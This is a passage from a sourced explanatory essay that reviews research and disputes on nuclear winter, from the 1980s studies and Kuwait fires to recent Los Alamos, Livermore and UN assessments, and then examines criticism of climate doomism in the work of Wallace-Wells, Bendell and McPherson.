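The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) ran the broadest check of the 1980s, a project whose members later met in Bangkok. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries worked on its 1985 report, *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*. They paid more attention to food supplies than to freezing temperatures. A rice crop can fail after a few nights near 15°C at the wrong stage of growth, and countries that escaped the cold would still lose imported grain, fertiliser and fuel. In the historical essay *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) concludes that the large studies of that period weakened the most extreme forecasts of freezing but reinforced the view that a superpower war would cool the planet catastrophically.

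According to Scouras and colleagues, researchers in the early 1990s using models that joined the atmosphere to the ocean found average temperature drops of 10 to 20°C on land, compared with about 35°C at the worst point in the TTAPS baseline. Research then almost stopped until 2007, when Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov published *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model*. They simulated the effect of 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere, about what a large war between the United States and Russia might produce. The average global temperature fell by 7 to 8°C for several years and was still 4°C down after a decade. Rain and snow decreased by 45 per cent.

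Those averages include the oceans, which cool slowly, so they understate the cooling on land, which is what the TTAPS figure describes. In the same simulation, summer temperatures fell by more than 20°C over much of North America and by more than 30°C over much of Eurasia. The TTAPS team was therefore not far wrong about the interiors of continents, provided that the smoke rose high enough. Their estimate of how long the cold would last, about 300 days, was less accurate, because sunlight heats soot and lifts it into the high stratosphere, and the early models could not track it that high.

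Robock and his colleagues assumed the 150 million tonnes of soot rather than calculating it. Their result, which they repeated with a different climate model in 2019, shows how the climate would respond to that much soot but does not establish whether burning cities would produce it.

The best-known estimate of deaths has the same starting point. In *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues fed six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, through models of climate, crops and fisheries. They estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. The India-Pakistan figure assumes 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each. For a war with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons, the estimate is about 255 million, so quoting "2 billion" without specifying the war can mislead.

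Xia's team also assumed that countries would stop trading food, which raises the death toll. Two other assumptions lower it. People would eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and governments would ration the remaining food to keep as many people as possible alive. The biologists writing with Ehrlich in 1983 ignored animal feed, so the newer work is more careful on this point. Xia's worst case would leave about three in four people without food, which is still short of extinction.

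### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, when Iraq was threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan warned on the ABC television programme *Nightline* that smoke might reach the upper atmosphere and damage harvests across South Asia. He compared the danger to the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to a "year without a summer" in Europe and North America. S. Fred Singer, who appeared with him, expected rain to wash the smoke out within days. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, and crews did not put out the last fire until November.

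Singer was much closer to the truth. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew through the plumes and reported their measurements in *Science* in 1992. The smoke absorbed 75 to 80 per cent of the sunlight over parts of the Gulf, so the effects beneath it were severe. But the fires gave off less soot than expected, and the smoke was less black, stayed low and soon disappeared. Hobbs and Radke judged that its global effects were probably insignificant. Sagan admitted the error in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). He wrote that it had been pitch black at noon and several degrees colder around the Gulf, but that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and Asia had been spared.

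Critics have used the episode ever since as a refutation of nuclear winter, which goes too far. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. Even at that rate for eight months, the wells would have produced about 800,000 tonnes:

3,400 tonnes × 240 days = 816,000 tonnes

The smallest war in Xia's study produces 5 million tonnes of soot, nearly all at once. Burning oil wells are also scattered over a desert, so they do not merge into a firestorm. The forecast still damaged Sagan's credibility, because critics had been telling him since 1984 that he was too sure about how high smoke would rise, and he then got that wrong on national television.

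### The same war and the same climate model

Research began to revive in 2007, when Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) modelled a much smaller war in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*. In their scenario, India and Pakistan fight a war in which 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs fall on cities in the subtropics. The bombs total 1.5 megatons, less than 0.03 per cent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. Brian Toon of the original TTAPS team helped to estimate the smoke. In the climate model, the world cooled by an average of 1.25°C for years, and rain and snow fell by a tenth. That cooling is roughly as large as the warming since the nineteenth century and would arrive too fast for farmers to adapt, though it falls short of a nuclear winter.

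Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss*, simulated the war again with a more complete model. They assumed 5 million tonnes of soot and found that the amount in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. The cooling would be 1.1°C in the first year and reach 1.6°C after five. The heated stratosphere would also lose 20 to 50 per cent of its ozone over populated areas.

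Four years later, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, modelled the same 100 bombs with the same climate model and found no nuclear winter (*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, 2018). When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot between about 9 and 13 kilometres up, as earlier researchers had done, they got similar cooling. They then simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rising smoke, and used the result as the starting point for the climate model. The simulated fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than Mills had assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain and snow could remove it.

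Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, compared the two groups and traced their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire. The Los Alamos team had modelled its fire on a suburban part of Atlanta. A fire with little fuel per square metre gives off less heat, so the air above it rises less strongly and the soot doesn't get as high. A dense city centre holds more fuel, and under light winds its fires can merge into a firestorm.

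Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen made this objection in a comment published in 2019, writing that the Los Alamos fire was "not typical of the type of mass fire" to expect in crowded Indian and Pakistani cities. The Los Alamos team answered that the firestorm in Hiroshima, a city of closely packed wooden buildings, had produced only about 20,000 tonnes of soot, less than the 37,000 tonnes from one of their simulated fires. This is a fair reply about the amount of soot, but it doesn't settle how high the soot went.

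A third group, Wagman and colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, then varied the fuel. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), they simulated individual smoke plumes with a weather model and fed the soot into a global climate model. According to ZME Science, fires in dense cities cooled the simulated world by 1 to 1.5°C, about three times as much as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, while suburban fires had little or no effect. The cooling from dense cities was about as strong as Mills had calculated but did not last as long.

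Livermore's result helps explain the disagreement. Los Alamos could be right about suburbs and Robock's group about city centres. In that case, the climate effects of a real war would depend on where the bombs fell and what stood there, and nobody has a good inventory of what would burn in Karachi or Mumbai.

### A two-word entry in a flight log

Teller had counted on rain to bring the smoke down, but water vapour also releases heat when it condenses, which makes the air rise further. In a 2022 study that Eos highlighted in *How can nuclear plumes reach the stratosphere*, Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps compared firestorms in dry and moist air and found that the plumes needed this heat to reach the stratosphere. A model therefore has to accurately represent both how much soot the moisture removes and how far it lifts the rest.

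Observations are scarce because Hiroshima is the only nuclear firestorm on record. In November 2026, Starr reported in *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* that Romps and his colleagues had found new evidence in the log of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the bomb. Ninety-seven minutes after the explosion, when the aircraft was about 757 kilometres away at a height of 7.4 kilometres, the navigator wrote "CLOUD GONE". According to a military memorandum, the cloud was hidden by haze and not by the curvature of the earth, so the top of the cloud must still have been above the horizon.

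If light travelled in straight lines, a cloud visible at that distance would have to be almost 16 kilometres tall. Air bends light downward, which lets an observer see further, so the cloud could have been shorter. Romps's team reconstructed the day's weather, ran 100,000 simulations and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the plume had reached at least 11.3 kilometres.

That is high enough to matter, because in the studies that predict cooling, soot starts in the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, and sunlight lifts it from there. It also counts against the suggestion by critics in the 1980s that clouds from city firestorms stop rising at about 10 kilometres. But the calculation depends on one sentence in a memorandum, and it gives only the height of the cloud's top, not the amount of soot up there. Hiroshima in 1945 also burned differently from how a modern concrete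 city would.

### Two official reviews

Congress requested an independent assessment in a defence act for 2021, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The report describes four possible wars, involving 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one, but the committee ran no models and did not say what any of these wars would do to the climate. Some of the largest uncertainties it found were what there is to burn, how fires spread through rubble, how much soot they produce and how high the soot rises. For example, the blast can put out flames or leave smouldering debris that starts larger fires.

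The committee also thought some earlier scenarios were too large, because researchers had sometimes assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal when about half is more likely. Speakers at the launch asked for less attention to extreme cases and more to the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Realistic inputs would improve the models, but a government that wants to know how bad a war could get will still need calculations of the extreme cases.

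The committee proposed that modelling groups reduce the disagreements by running their models on the same inputs and comparing the results, as climate scientists have done for decades. Little has come of this so far. In October 2026 Toon complained, in the announcement of a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that no federal agency had set up a research programme. He also wrote that deaths from environmental change and social breakdown could approach the population of the planet, a higher toll than Xia estimated.

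The United Nations is preparing its own assessment. In November 2024 a General Assembly committee voted to create a scientific panel, with 144 states in favour, including China. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against and the United States abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024). The Secretary-General appointed 21 experts in July 2025. They cover agriculture, public health and economics as well as the atmosphere, and will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026 and had a session scheduled in Geneva in September. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) notes that the work was still under way in November.

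### Universities and weapons laboratories

Ross argues that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have stressed the uncertainties. He thinks Los Alamos stands to benefit from a nuclear force built for first strikes, which makes much less sense if Sagan was right that the attacker would suffer too. He adds that the laboratories do not work with the university scientists, who learn about the laboratories' projects from conferences and publications.

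Ross's main evidence is testimony that Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, gave to the National Academies committee in 2023. Dubey brought up national security without being asked and said that scientists should be "very even handed". Ross replies that a forecast of severe cooling can be impartial, and that someone who prefers moderate estimates regardless of the evidence is biased. This is a good argument against a general preference for moderate estimates, but it is weaker as a reading of Dubey, whose rambling answer did not quite state that preference.

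An institution's interest in a result, like the political views of the critics in the 1980s, is a reason to check the work but does not make it wrong. A laboratory that would rather not find a nuclear winter might, without being dishonest, settle too quickly on simulating a fire that sends little smoke high into the atmosphere. Robock's objection about the fuel in Indian and Pakistani cities would be just as strong if a university had run the Los Alamos simulation, because it concerns the fire itself.

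The Livermore study also fits poorly with a purely institutional explanation. Wagman and colleagues worked at a weapons laboratory, with money from the same nuclear security agency that paid for the Los Alamos study, yet they found substantial cooling from fires in dense cities. That agency also paid for the National Academies review, whose committee declined to take either side.

University scientists have interests and commitments too. Mills and his co-authors ended their abstract with a call to eliminate nuclear weapons. A Swiss government task force on disarmament paid for one of the later studies of an India–Pakistan war, and Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons paid for another. Much of the work that supports severe cooling also comes from Robock, Toon and their collaborators, so papers that agree may not be independent checks on one another.

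The UN panel has members with ties to both sides, including Dubey, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair and a doctor who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, said at the first meeting that he hoped to show "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race" (Nation Thailand, *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, 2025). That claim is stronger than anything in Xia's results, and he made it before the panel had assessed the evidence.

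### Sagan's reputation

People often say the dispute kept Sagan out of the National Academy of Sciences. In 1992 members took the unusual step of challenging his nomination, and he did not get enough votes. The biologist Lynn Margulis, an Academy member and his former wife, wrote to him that the reason was jealousy, and mentioned his outspokenness on nuclear winter along with his charm and skill as a communicator.

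Her letter gives one sympathetic member's view of a confidential decision. Other explanations fit just as well. Many scientists distrusted Sagan as a television personality, and some thought his research too thin for membership. Harvard had denied him tenure in 1968, long before nuclear winter or *Cosmos*. The Kuwait forecast, only a year before the vote, cannot have helped, but nobody has shown that nuclear winter decided the vote. In 1994 the Academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal.

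Working on nuclear winter did not ruin the careers of the rest of the team. Toon has published about 400 scientific papers and won major medals from the American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society. If there was a penalty, it seems to have fallen on Carl Sagan, who publicized the work.

### Why governments lost interest

Scouras and colleagues think the end of the Cold War was the main reason government interest in nuclear winter ended. Once a large war seemed unlikely, officials had more pressing things to pay for. This cannot be the whole explanation, because by the reviewers' own count, publications on the subject had already dropped to one or two a year in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Interest also didn't rise in step with the danger when India and Pakistan built up their arsenals, North Korea tested weapons and Russia invaded Ukraine.

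The reviewers add three other causes. Only disarmament or very deep cuts would remove the risk of nuclear winter, and many officials thought such cuts would weaken deterrence. The science was uncertain, and no one could test it. The subject had also been political from the start, which gave officials a "ready excuse" to ignore it.

These are hard to separate. An official who wanted to keep a large arsenal could have pointed to the uncertainty even if Sagan had not written for *Parade*, so the publicity may have done less harm than his critics suppose. It also had benefits. After the TTAPS announcement, Congress held several hearings and ordered two Pentagon reports, and government agencies paid for much of the research that followed, though some of that funding began earlier. The researchers who revived the subject in 2007 drew far less public attention. Congress has held no hearings on their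 findings, and foundations and campaign groups have paid for much of their work.

### Did nuclear winter change arms policy?

The strongest evidence for an effect comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In an interview in 2000, he said that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. Ross writes that Gorbachev took the prospect far more seriously than the Reagan administration did.

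But Gorbachev was speaking more than a decade afterwards, and he had other reasons to want fewer weapons, including their cost and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In 1984, before Gorbachev took power, the political scientist Leon Goure testified to Congress that there was no public sign that nuclear winter had influenced Soviet strategy or civil defence. Soviet officials cited nuclear winter mainly to argue that the United States should accept their arms control proposals, and the CIA suspected them of using it for propaganda.

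Reagan also used the idea of nuclear winter to justify the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the idea significantly affected the arms reductions of the late 1980s, and they call it speculative to credit it with ending the Cold War. The United States and Russia have since dismantled most of their warheads, but each still has several thousand, well above the 500 to 2,000 that Sagan had proposed for the whole world.

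## What do climate scientists object to in climate doomism?

Climate scientists object to doomism mainly because it is false. The evidence does not show that catastrophic warming or the collapse of society is now unavoidable, and many scientists also think that believing it is unavoidable discourages people from acting. Critics of the nuclear winter warning accused Carl Sagan of treating a worst case as the likely outcome, whereas a climate doomist treats the worst case as certain. But critics have also used the word "doomist" for writers who never said it was too late, and the best-known case involved a magazine article.

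### "The Uninhabitable Earth"

On 9 July 2017, *New York* magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", an article of about 7,000 words by the journalist David Wallace-Wells on what heat, hunger, disease and war could do to people if nobody cut greenhouse gas emissions. People shared it on Facebook more than 132,000 times within days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn State climatologist criticizes terrifying NY Mag climate change story*.

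Michael Mann, a climatologist then at Pennsylvania State University whom Wallace-Wells had interviewed but not quoted, objected on Facebook to the article's "doomist framing". He said the article argued that climate change would make the earth uninhabitable by the end of the century. He wrote that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a line Sagan had made famous, and that the article had none. Mann's summary fits the article's title better than its text, in which Wallace-Wells wrote that "parts of the Earth" would probably become "close to uninhabitable".

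Sixteen scientists then reviewed the article line by line for Climate Feedback, a website where researchers check climate journalism. In *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on "The Uninhabitable Earth" gets wrong* (2017), they rated the article's credibility "low", and most tagged it as alarmist, unclear and misleading.

Some of their comments, now on the Science Feedback website, concern plain errors. Wallace-Wells had written that satellite data showed the world warming more than twice as fast since 1998 as scientists had thought. In fact, one research group had corrected its own satellite record, which had shown less warming than other records. Carl Mears, who works on that record, said the sentence was true of the group's record but misleading. The corrected trend was about 2.6 times the old one for the period starting in 1998, but only 1.6 times for the period starting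 in 1999, because 1998 was an unusually hot year. People who deny that the world is warming had long started from 1998 for the same reason.

Wallace-Wells also wrote that temperatures had shifted by ten degrees or more in a single decade. The reviewer Alexis Berg knew of such jumps in Greenland but not in the global average. Wallace-Wells wrongly implied that the IPCC's climate models leave out the extra sunlight that the earth absorbs as ice melts. He predicted unprecedented drought "nearly everywhere food is today produced", but Richard Betts of the British Met Office pointed out that the world should get wetter on average, with more drought in some regions and less in others.

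The passage on methane was the most alarming. Wallace-Wells wrote that Arctic permafrost holds twice as much carbon as the atmosphere's current burden, all of it "scheduled to be released", partly as a gas with 86 times the warming power of carbon dioxide. Charles Koven, who studies permafrost, replied that most of the old carbon would come out as carbon dioxide. The figure of 86 also compares equal weights of the two gases, and a molecule of carbon dioxide weighs 2.75 times as much as one of methane. For the same amount of carbon, the ratio is therefore much lower:

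86 ÷ 2.75 = 31

Even that figure covers only the first years after release, since methane soon turns into carbon dioxide in the air.

Other complaints were about what Wallace-Wells left out. He described the world at two, four and six degrees of warming without saying how likely each was, and Berg thought even a rough discussion of the probabilities would have helped. Two reviewers had some sympathy for the article. David Archer of the University of Chicago agreed that it had errors but thought its overall thrust was neither wrong nor wildly misleading. Victor Venema of the University of Bonn thought it was good to explore unlikely outcomes that make up much of the total risk, though he too found that the article's errors tended to exaggerate that risk.

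Within a week, Wallace-Wells published an annotated edition of his article with interview quotations, citations and further context for the disputed claims. Its introduction, reposted by Desdemona Despair, listed "four corrections and adjustments". He conceded that the satellite story was much less alarming than its headlines, and changed the ten-degree jump in a decade to five degrees in thirteen years. He did not correct the methane passage.

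The review supports the charge of exaggeration well, but the charge of doomism less so. Wallace-Wells described what would happen if people did nothing, which implies that they could do something.

### Deep Adaptation

Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability at the University of Cumbria, went further. In *Deep Adaptation* (2018), he asked readers to reconsider their work and lives in the face of "an inevitable near term social collapse" (abstract, reprinted in the blog post *A Map for Navigating Climate Tragedy*). He published the paper himself after a sustainability accounting journal rejected it. Readers downloaded it more than 450,000 times in two years, and Extinction Rebellion, a British movement that uses civil disobedience to demand climate action, gave him a chapter in its handbook.

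In December 2020 the *New York Times* reported on Bendell's following in an article available on thinc.blog as *Choose Your Spirit Rock in the Workshop of Doom* (2020). The climate scientist Kate Marvel told the newspaper that melting ice was not an example of a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a change becomes self-sustaining. "You make it cold. You get ice," she said. Bendell advised the reporter not to talk to Marvel but to "just actually go and look at the stuff yourself."

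Galen Hall, a 23-year-old researcher, had already done so. He and his friend Tom Nicholas, a doctoral student in physics, belonged to Extinction Rebellion, and Bendell's paper had affected them deeply. With Colleen Schmidt, a biology graduate, they checked its sources and concluded that its science was wrong. In *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt, 2020), they thank Betts and several other climate scientists for checking their claims.

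Nicholas and colleagues concentrated on two processes that Bendell had used to argue that warming was running out of control. One was the loss of Arctic summer sea ice. Bendell had relied on the oceanographer Peter Wadhams, who expected the ice to disappear within a few years and the loss to increase the warming from carbon dioxide by half, or about 0.4°C. The research that Nicholas and colleagues cite puts the total effect at 0.15 to 0.2°C, about half of which has already happened. Wadhams had also forecast ice-free summers by 2018, but the Arctic still had summer ice.

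The other process was the release of methane from the seabed and permafrost. Bendell had cited measurements from the blog Arctic News, which once drew a curve through Arctic temperatures to forecast 20°C of global warming by 2040. According to Nicholas and colleagues, Arctic permafrost and methane ice release 2 to 10 million tons of methane a year, while fossil fuels release about 100 million.

They also thought Bendell had confused "nonlinear" with "unstoppable". They pointed out that a child's height changes nonlinearly, and that extending a baby's growth in a straight line would make an 80-year-old 100 feet tall. They complained that he had never defined societal collapse or explained how it would happen. They thought some form of collapse was plausible if governments failed to act, and rejected only the claim that it was inevitable.

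Bendell issued a revised edition on 27 July 2020, thirteen days after their critique. He listed the changes in an article reposted on Scoop as *Debating The Pros And Cons Of Deep Adaptation?*. He defined collapse, added references to peer-reviewed research, and toned down the language so that readers would not think a massive release of methane from the seabed was already under way. He also made clear that his belief that collapse was inevitable was a personal view, which the paper did not prove. He said the original text had already stated this but admitted that its abstract had not made it clear.

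In a longer answer, *To criticise Deep Adaptation, start here*, published in openDemocracy, he accused the three critics of 26 misrepresentations. He had a point in at least one case, because their essay implied that he had given up on cutting emissions, while his paper had called such work "more critical than ever". He also argued that the emotional pain of bad news is a reason to deliver it carefully, not to withhold it.

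But Bendell backed away from the word "inevitable", which was the critics' main target. He defined collapse as an "uneven ending" of normal ways of obtaining such things as food, shelter, security, pleasure, identity and meaning. This definition did not make his view easier to test. Some people are always losing some of these, so it is hard to say what would show that collapse had not begun.

In *The Alarmists Were Right and That Matters Now More Than Ever*, Bendell (2026) argues that a dozen disputed claims in his paper are now close to consensus because they have been "reviewed by reality". All twelve are about the climate, and even if they are all correct, they do not establish that societies must collapse, a point he had accepted in 2020.

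### Extinction by Thanksgiving

*Deep Adaptation* cited a webpage by Guy McPherson, a retired University of Arizona ecologist, about a scenario in which collapsing societies abandon their nuclear power stations and the meltdowns kill everyone. Bendell says he cited this view to discuss it, and that he considers human extinction this century possible but not certain or probable.

McPherson gave dates for his predictions. In 2008, according to Nicholas and colleagues, he predicted the end of civilisation by 2018, and in 2012 he predicted that warming would kill much of humanity by 2020. He later told a New Zealand broadcaster that he could not imagine a human on the planet in ten years, which the Daily Caller News Foundation presented as a deadline in *Biologist Says Humanity Won't Survive To See Thanksgiving 2026*. The Georgia Straight's *Climate Cassandra Guy McPherson makes a case* explains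 that his reasoning again began with Arctic methane, which he expected to push global warming abruptly to 4°C.

On 24 November 2026, McPherson (2026) wrote in *Uninhabitable Earth Draws Near* that he was "pleasantly surprised" that humans still existed. He admitted that he had wrongly predicted their extinction, but said he had relied on the work of other scholars, who were also wrong. This explanation understates his own responsibility, since climate scientists had been telling him for years that he misread their work.

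Because McPherson named a date, anyone could see that he was wrong, which is harder when someone claims that collapse is "already unfolding". But his mistake may also damage the credibility of other climate scientists. In June, Worrall (2026) used McPherson's forecast in *Oh No, We're All Dead*, a post on the climate-sceptic website Watts Up With That, to ask whether failed "climate doomsday prophecies" were backfiring. Mann had called McPherson's rhetoric "extremely destructive" years earlier, but a reader who already distrusts climate scientists may not distinguish between the two men.

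### "We have 12 years"

The most widespread date came from a more respectable source, the IPCC, which reported in October 2018 that the world was likely to reach 1.5°C of warming between 2030 and 2052 if it kept warming at the same rate. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) explains that this was 12 to 34 years away. Headline writers presented only the 12 years, as a deadline for preventing catastrophe, and school strikers and members of Extinction Rebellion soon adopted it.

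The Oxford physicist Myles Allen, who helped lead the writing of the report's opening chapter, supported the school strikes. But he was disturbed to hear that a colleague's 11-year-old had come home in tears after being told that civilisation might not last long enough for her to have children. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric*, Allen (2019) argued that the slogan was misleading whether it meant that climate chaos would arrive in 12 years or that people had 12 years to prevent it.

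His best estimate was that warming had just passed 1°C and would reach 1.5°C around 2040. To get there by 2030, both the warming so far and its speed had to be near the high end of their ranges, at 1.2°C and 0.25°C per decade:

(1.5 − 1.2) ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 decades, or 12 years

Even then, Allen wrote, another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers, who would be taxpayers by 2030. He asked, "And what will they think then?" He worried more about the unlucky minority whom climate change would hit hardest, and about relations between countries breaking down as warming rose from two degrees to three.

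The other reading has more basis in the report. In scenarios with a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C, emissions fell by about half by 2030. Allen objected that people would have to start cutting at once to achieve this, so they did not have 12 years to act. Nor would they have lost if they missed the target, because each further year of emissions would leave more carbon dioxide for the next generation to remove. He estimated that removing one year's 40 billion tonnes, at £200 a tonne, would cost £8 trillion. He wanted protesters to be angry about the injustice of leaving that cost to the next generation instead of about a deadline.

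Asayama and colleagues feared that the deadline would make people cynical about climate science when 2030 came and no disaster followed. They also warned that politicians might move the deadline, for example by declaring that briefly exceeding 1.5°C did not count, or by supporting solar geoengineering, which would reflect sunlight to keep the earth cool while emissions continued. They urged the IPCC to challenge the slogan openly, since its silence looked like approval.

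Daniel Swain, a climate scientist at UCLA and one of the reviewers of Wallace-Wells's article, agreed that there was no "magical threshold" for a habitable climate, but still thought 2030 was a useful target because the coming decade mattered so much (UCLA's *Daniel Swain in InsideClimate News*). The 2030 slogan had drawn attention to a real target by dropping its condition, "if we want to stay below 1.5°C".

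### When emissions stop

Scientists used to think that the world would keep warming for decades after people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, because the oceans heat up slowly. Mann (2023) explains why most no longer think so. In early modelling experiments, researchers switched off emissions but held the amount of carbon dioxide in the air constant. In reality that amount would fall, because the oceans would keep absorbing the gas with nothing to replace it. When modellers included this, the weakening greenhouse effect roughly cancelled out the delayed warming. The modelled temperature levels off within a few years of emissions reaching net zero, the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit.

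The final level of warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted in total, and the relationship is nearly linear. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that it is "too late" to act. If warming were already beyond human control, stopping emissions would make little difference, but in climate models it stops the warming.

It also explains why 1.5°C is not the edge of a cliff. Mann compares climate change to a dangerous highway, on which a driver who misses one exit should take the next. He cites IPCC estimates of the share of species that warming could put at risk of extinction:

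| Warming | Species lost, up to |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 14% |
| 2°C | 18% |
| 3°C | 29% |
| 4°C | 39% |
| 5°C | 48% |

The loss grows by roughly 10 percentage points for each degree of warming. These losses are terrible, but the next half-degree is still worth preventing at every level of warming in the table.

Temperatures would level off only approximately after net zero. Some models show a few tenths of a degree of further warming over the following decades, and others show similar cooling. Burning less coal would also cause some warming, because it would clear the air of sulphate particles that now cool the planet. Mann expects lower methane and soot emissions to offset most of this warming, but that depends on people cutting those emissions too.

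Thawing permafrost would add carbon that nobody chose to emit. Koven's central estimate was about 20 billion tonnes of carbon for each degree of warming. Converted to carbon dioxide, that is:

20 × 44/12 = 73 billion tonnes

People emit that much in less than two years, so permafrost would use up part of the remaining allowance but would not replace human emissions as the main source. Koven added that the uncertainty was high and that he could not rule out a more serious release.

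Tipping points are harder to quantify. A reply to Allen on the blog Tax Research UK called it "bizarre" that he had not considered them. Some ice sheets and ecosystems probably have tipping points, and one much-discussed paper suggested that crossing one could set off a cascade of others. According to Nicholas and colleagues, that paper was a speculative essay without new modelling. It put the lowest temperature at which a cascade could start at 2°C of warming and described changes that would take centuries or millennia. That is a reason for caution about 2°C, but not evidence that collapse within decades is already certain.

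A steady temperature would not undo the damage either. The seas would keep rising for centuries, by around a metre even if emissions fell in line with the 1.5°C target.

A bigger limit to the argument is that the models show what would happen if emissions reached zero, not that governments will get them there. The claim that "we can no longer stop the warming" is wrong about physics, but no climate model can refute the claim that we won't, because that is a political forecast. Bendell's claim was partly a political forecast, since he was predicting how societies would behave.

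### Who gains from despair?

Mann often pairs his factual claim with one about doomism's effects. In a 2024 talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Forget 'doomers.' Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says*, he said he did not think the science justified doomism and that doomism "potentially leads us down a path of inaction". The second claim needs evidence about how people respond to doomism, and it could be wrong even if the first is right.

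Nicholas and colleagues similarly argued to their fellow activists that there is no reason to get arrested trying to change government policies if governments are about to collapse anyway. They also cited a large survey in which people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to act, though that belief may be a convenient excuse for people who have already given up. Yet they admitted that Bendell's paper had driven some readers to do more. In one of their own examples, believing in doom led to reckless action rather than paralysis. A protester who helped disrupt the London Underground, against the wishes of most of the movement, reportedly justified it with McPherson's predictions.

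In *Action on climate change faces new threat*, a 2025 extract from their book *Science Under Siege*, Mann and the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez argue that doomism helps polluters and oil-producing states in two ways. It persuades potential campaigners that their cause is hopeless, and it turns activists against mainstream climate scientists. Mann and Hotez write that bots and trolls have "carefully nurtured" this division and that sincere people then join in without realising whom they are helping.

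Fossil fuel companies would probably benefit if campaigners gave up, but this does not show that the companies caused the despair. The tweets Mann and Hotez quote show that some doomers are hostile to them, but not who amplified that hostility. Bendell made much the same accusation in the other direction, warning in 2020 that "the nuclear lobby" was trying to split the environmental movement. The Scottish writer Alastair McIntosh was more charitable in a book extract published by RealClimate (2020), where he said he thought alarmists were misusing science but presumed they meant well. Bendell does seem to have meant well, as he founded a forum to support people distressed by the thought of collapse.

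The word "doomism" also encourages arguments about motive, because it covers so many people. In his annotations on the 2020 critique, Bendell objected that the label was undefined and pejorative. According to a hostile review, Another End of the World's *I Read Michael Mann's The New Climate War* (2021), Mann had put Wallace-Wells, Bendell, McPherson and the novelist Jonathan Franzen into a single chapter of an earlier book, and had labelled Extinction Rebellion "soft doomism". Mann and Hotez define soft doomism as the view that cutting emissions will not be enough on its own to prevent catastrophic warming. Some respected climate scientists hold this view, which is different from saying that nothing will work.

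### "Hopium"

Those who think the situation is worse than Mann allows have their own insult, "hopium", from "hope" and "opium", which implies that someone is selling comfort to addicts. Eliot Jacobson, who calls himself a doomer and had about 75,000 followers on Twitter, wrote that he loathed Mann and Katharine Hayhoe, another prominent climate scientist, and called them "hopium addicts". McPherson wrote in *Killing the Natives* that he hoped he had recovered from his own case of hopium.

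The charge is unfair to much of what Mann and Hayhoe tell the public. They say both that people must act now and that acting will make a difference. Mann has written that dangerous climate change "cannot be avoided" because it has already arrived. He also says that climate models underestimate several of its effects, including rising seas and the loss of ice sheets.

A better version of the complaint is that when a scientist says the world *can* still stay below 1.5°C, listeners may think it probably will. This is the reverse of the problem with "a billion could die", which listeners may take as a forecast. In his 2024 talk Mann said it was not too late to stay below 1.5°C because the remaining obstacles were "entirely political". But a political obstacle can be as hard to remove as a physical one, and people who need to plan for floods and failed harvests want to know how much warming to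 expect as well as how little is possible.

Several scientists think colleagues have obscured this. Kevin Anderson, a British climate scientist, has accused much of the field of not questioning official assumptions for fear of losing funding and prestige. James Hansen, who told newspaper readers in 1989 that he was not an alarmist, accused the United Nations in 2023 of lying about its targets. "They know the 1.5°C and 2°C global warming targets are dead," he wrote. He also thinks the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than most researchers believe, and wants them to consider geoengineering. Robert Watson, a former chair of the IPCC, attacked the idea that people can keep burning fossil fuels and rely on future scientists to bring the temperature back down (Tyndall Centre's *The overshoot myth*).

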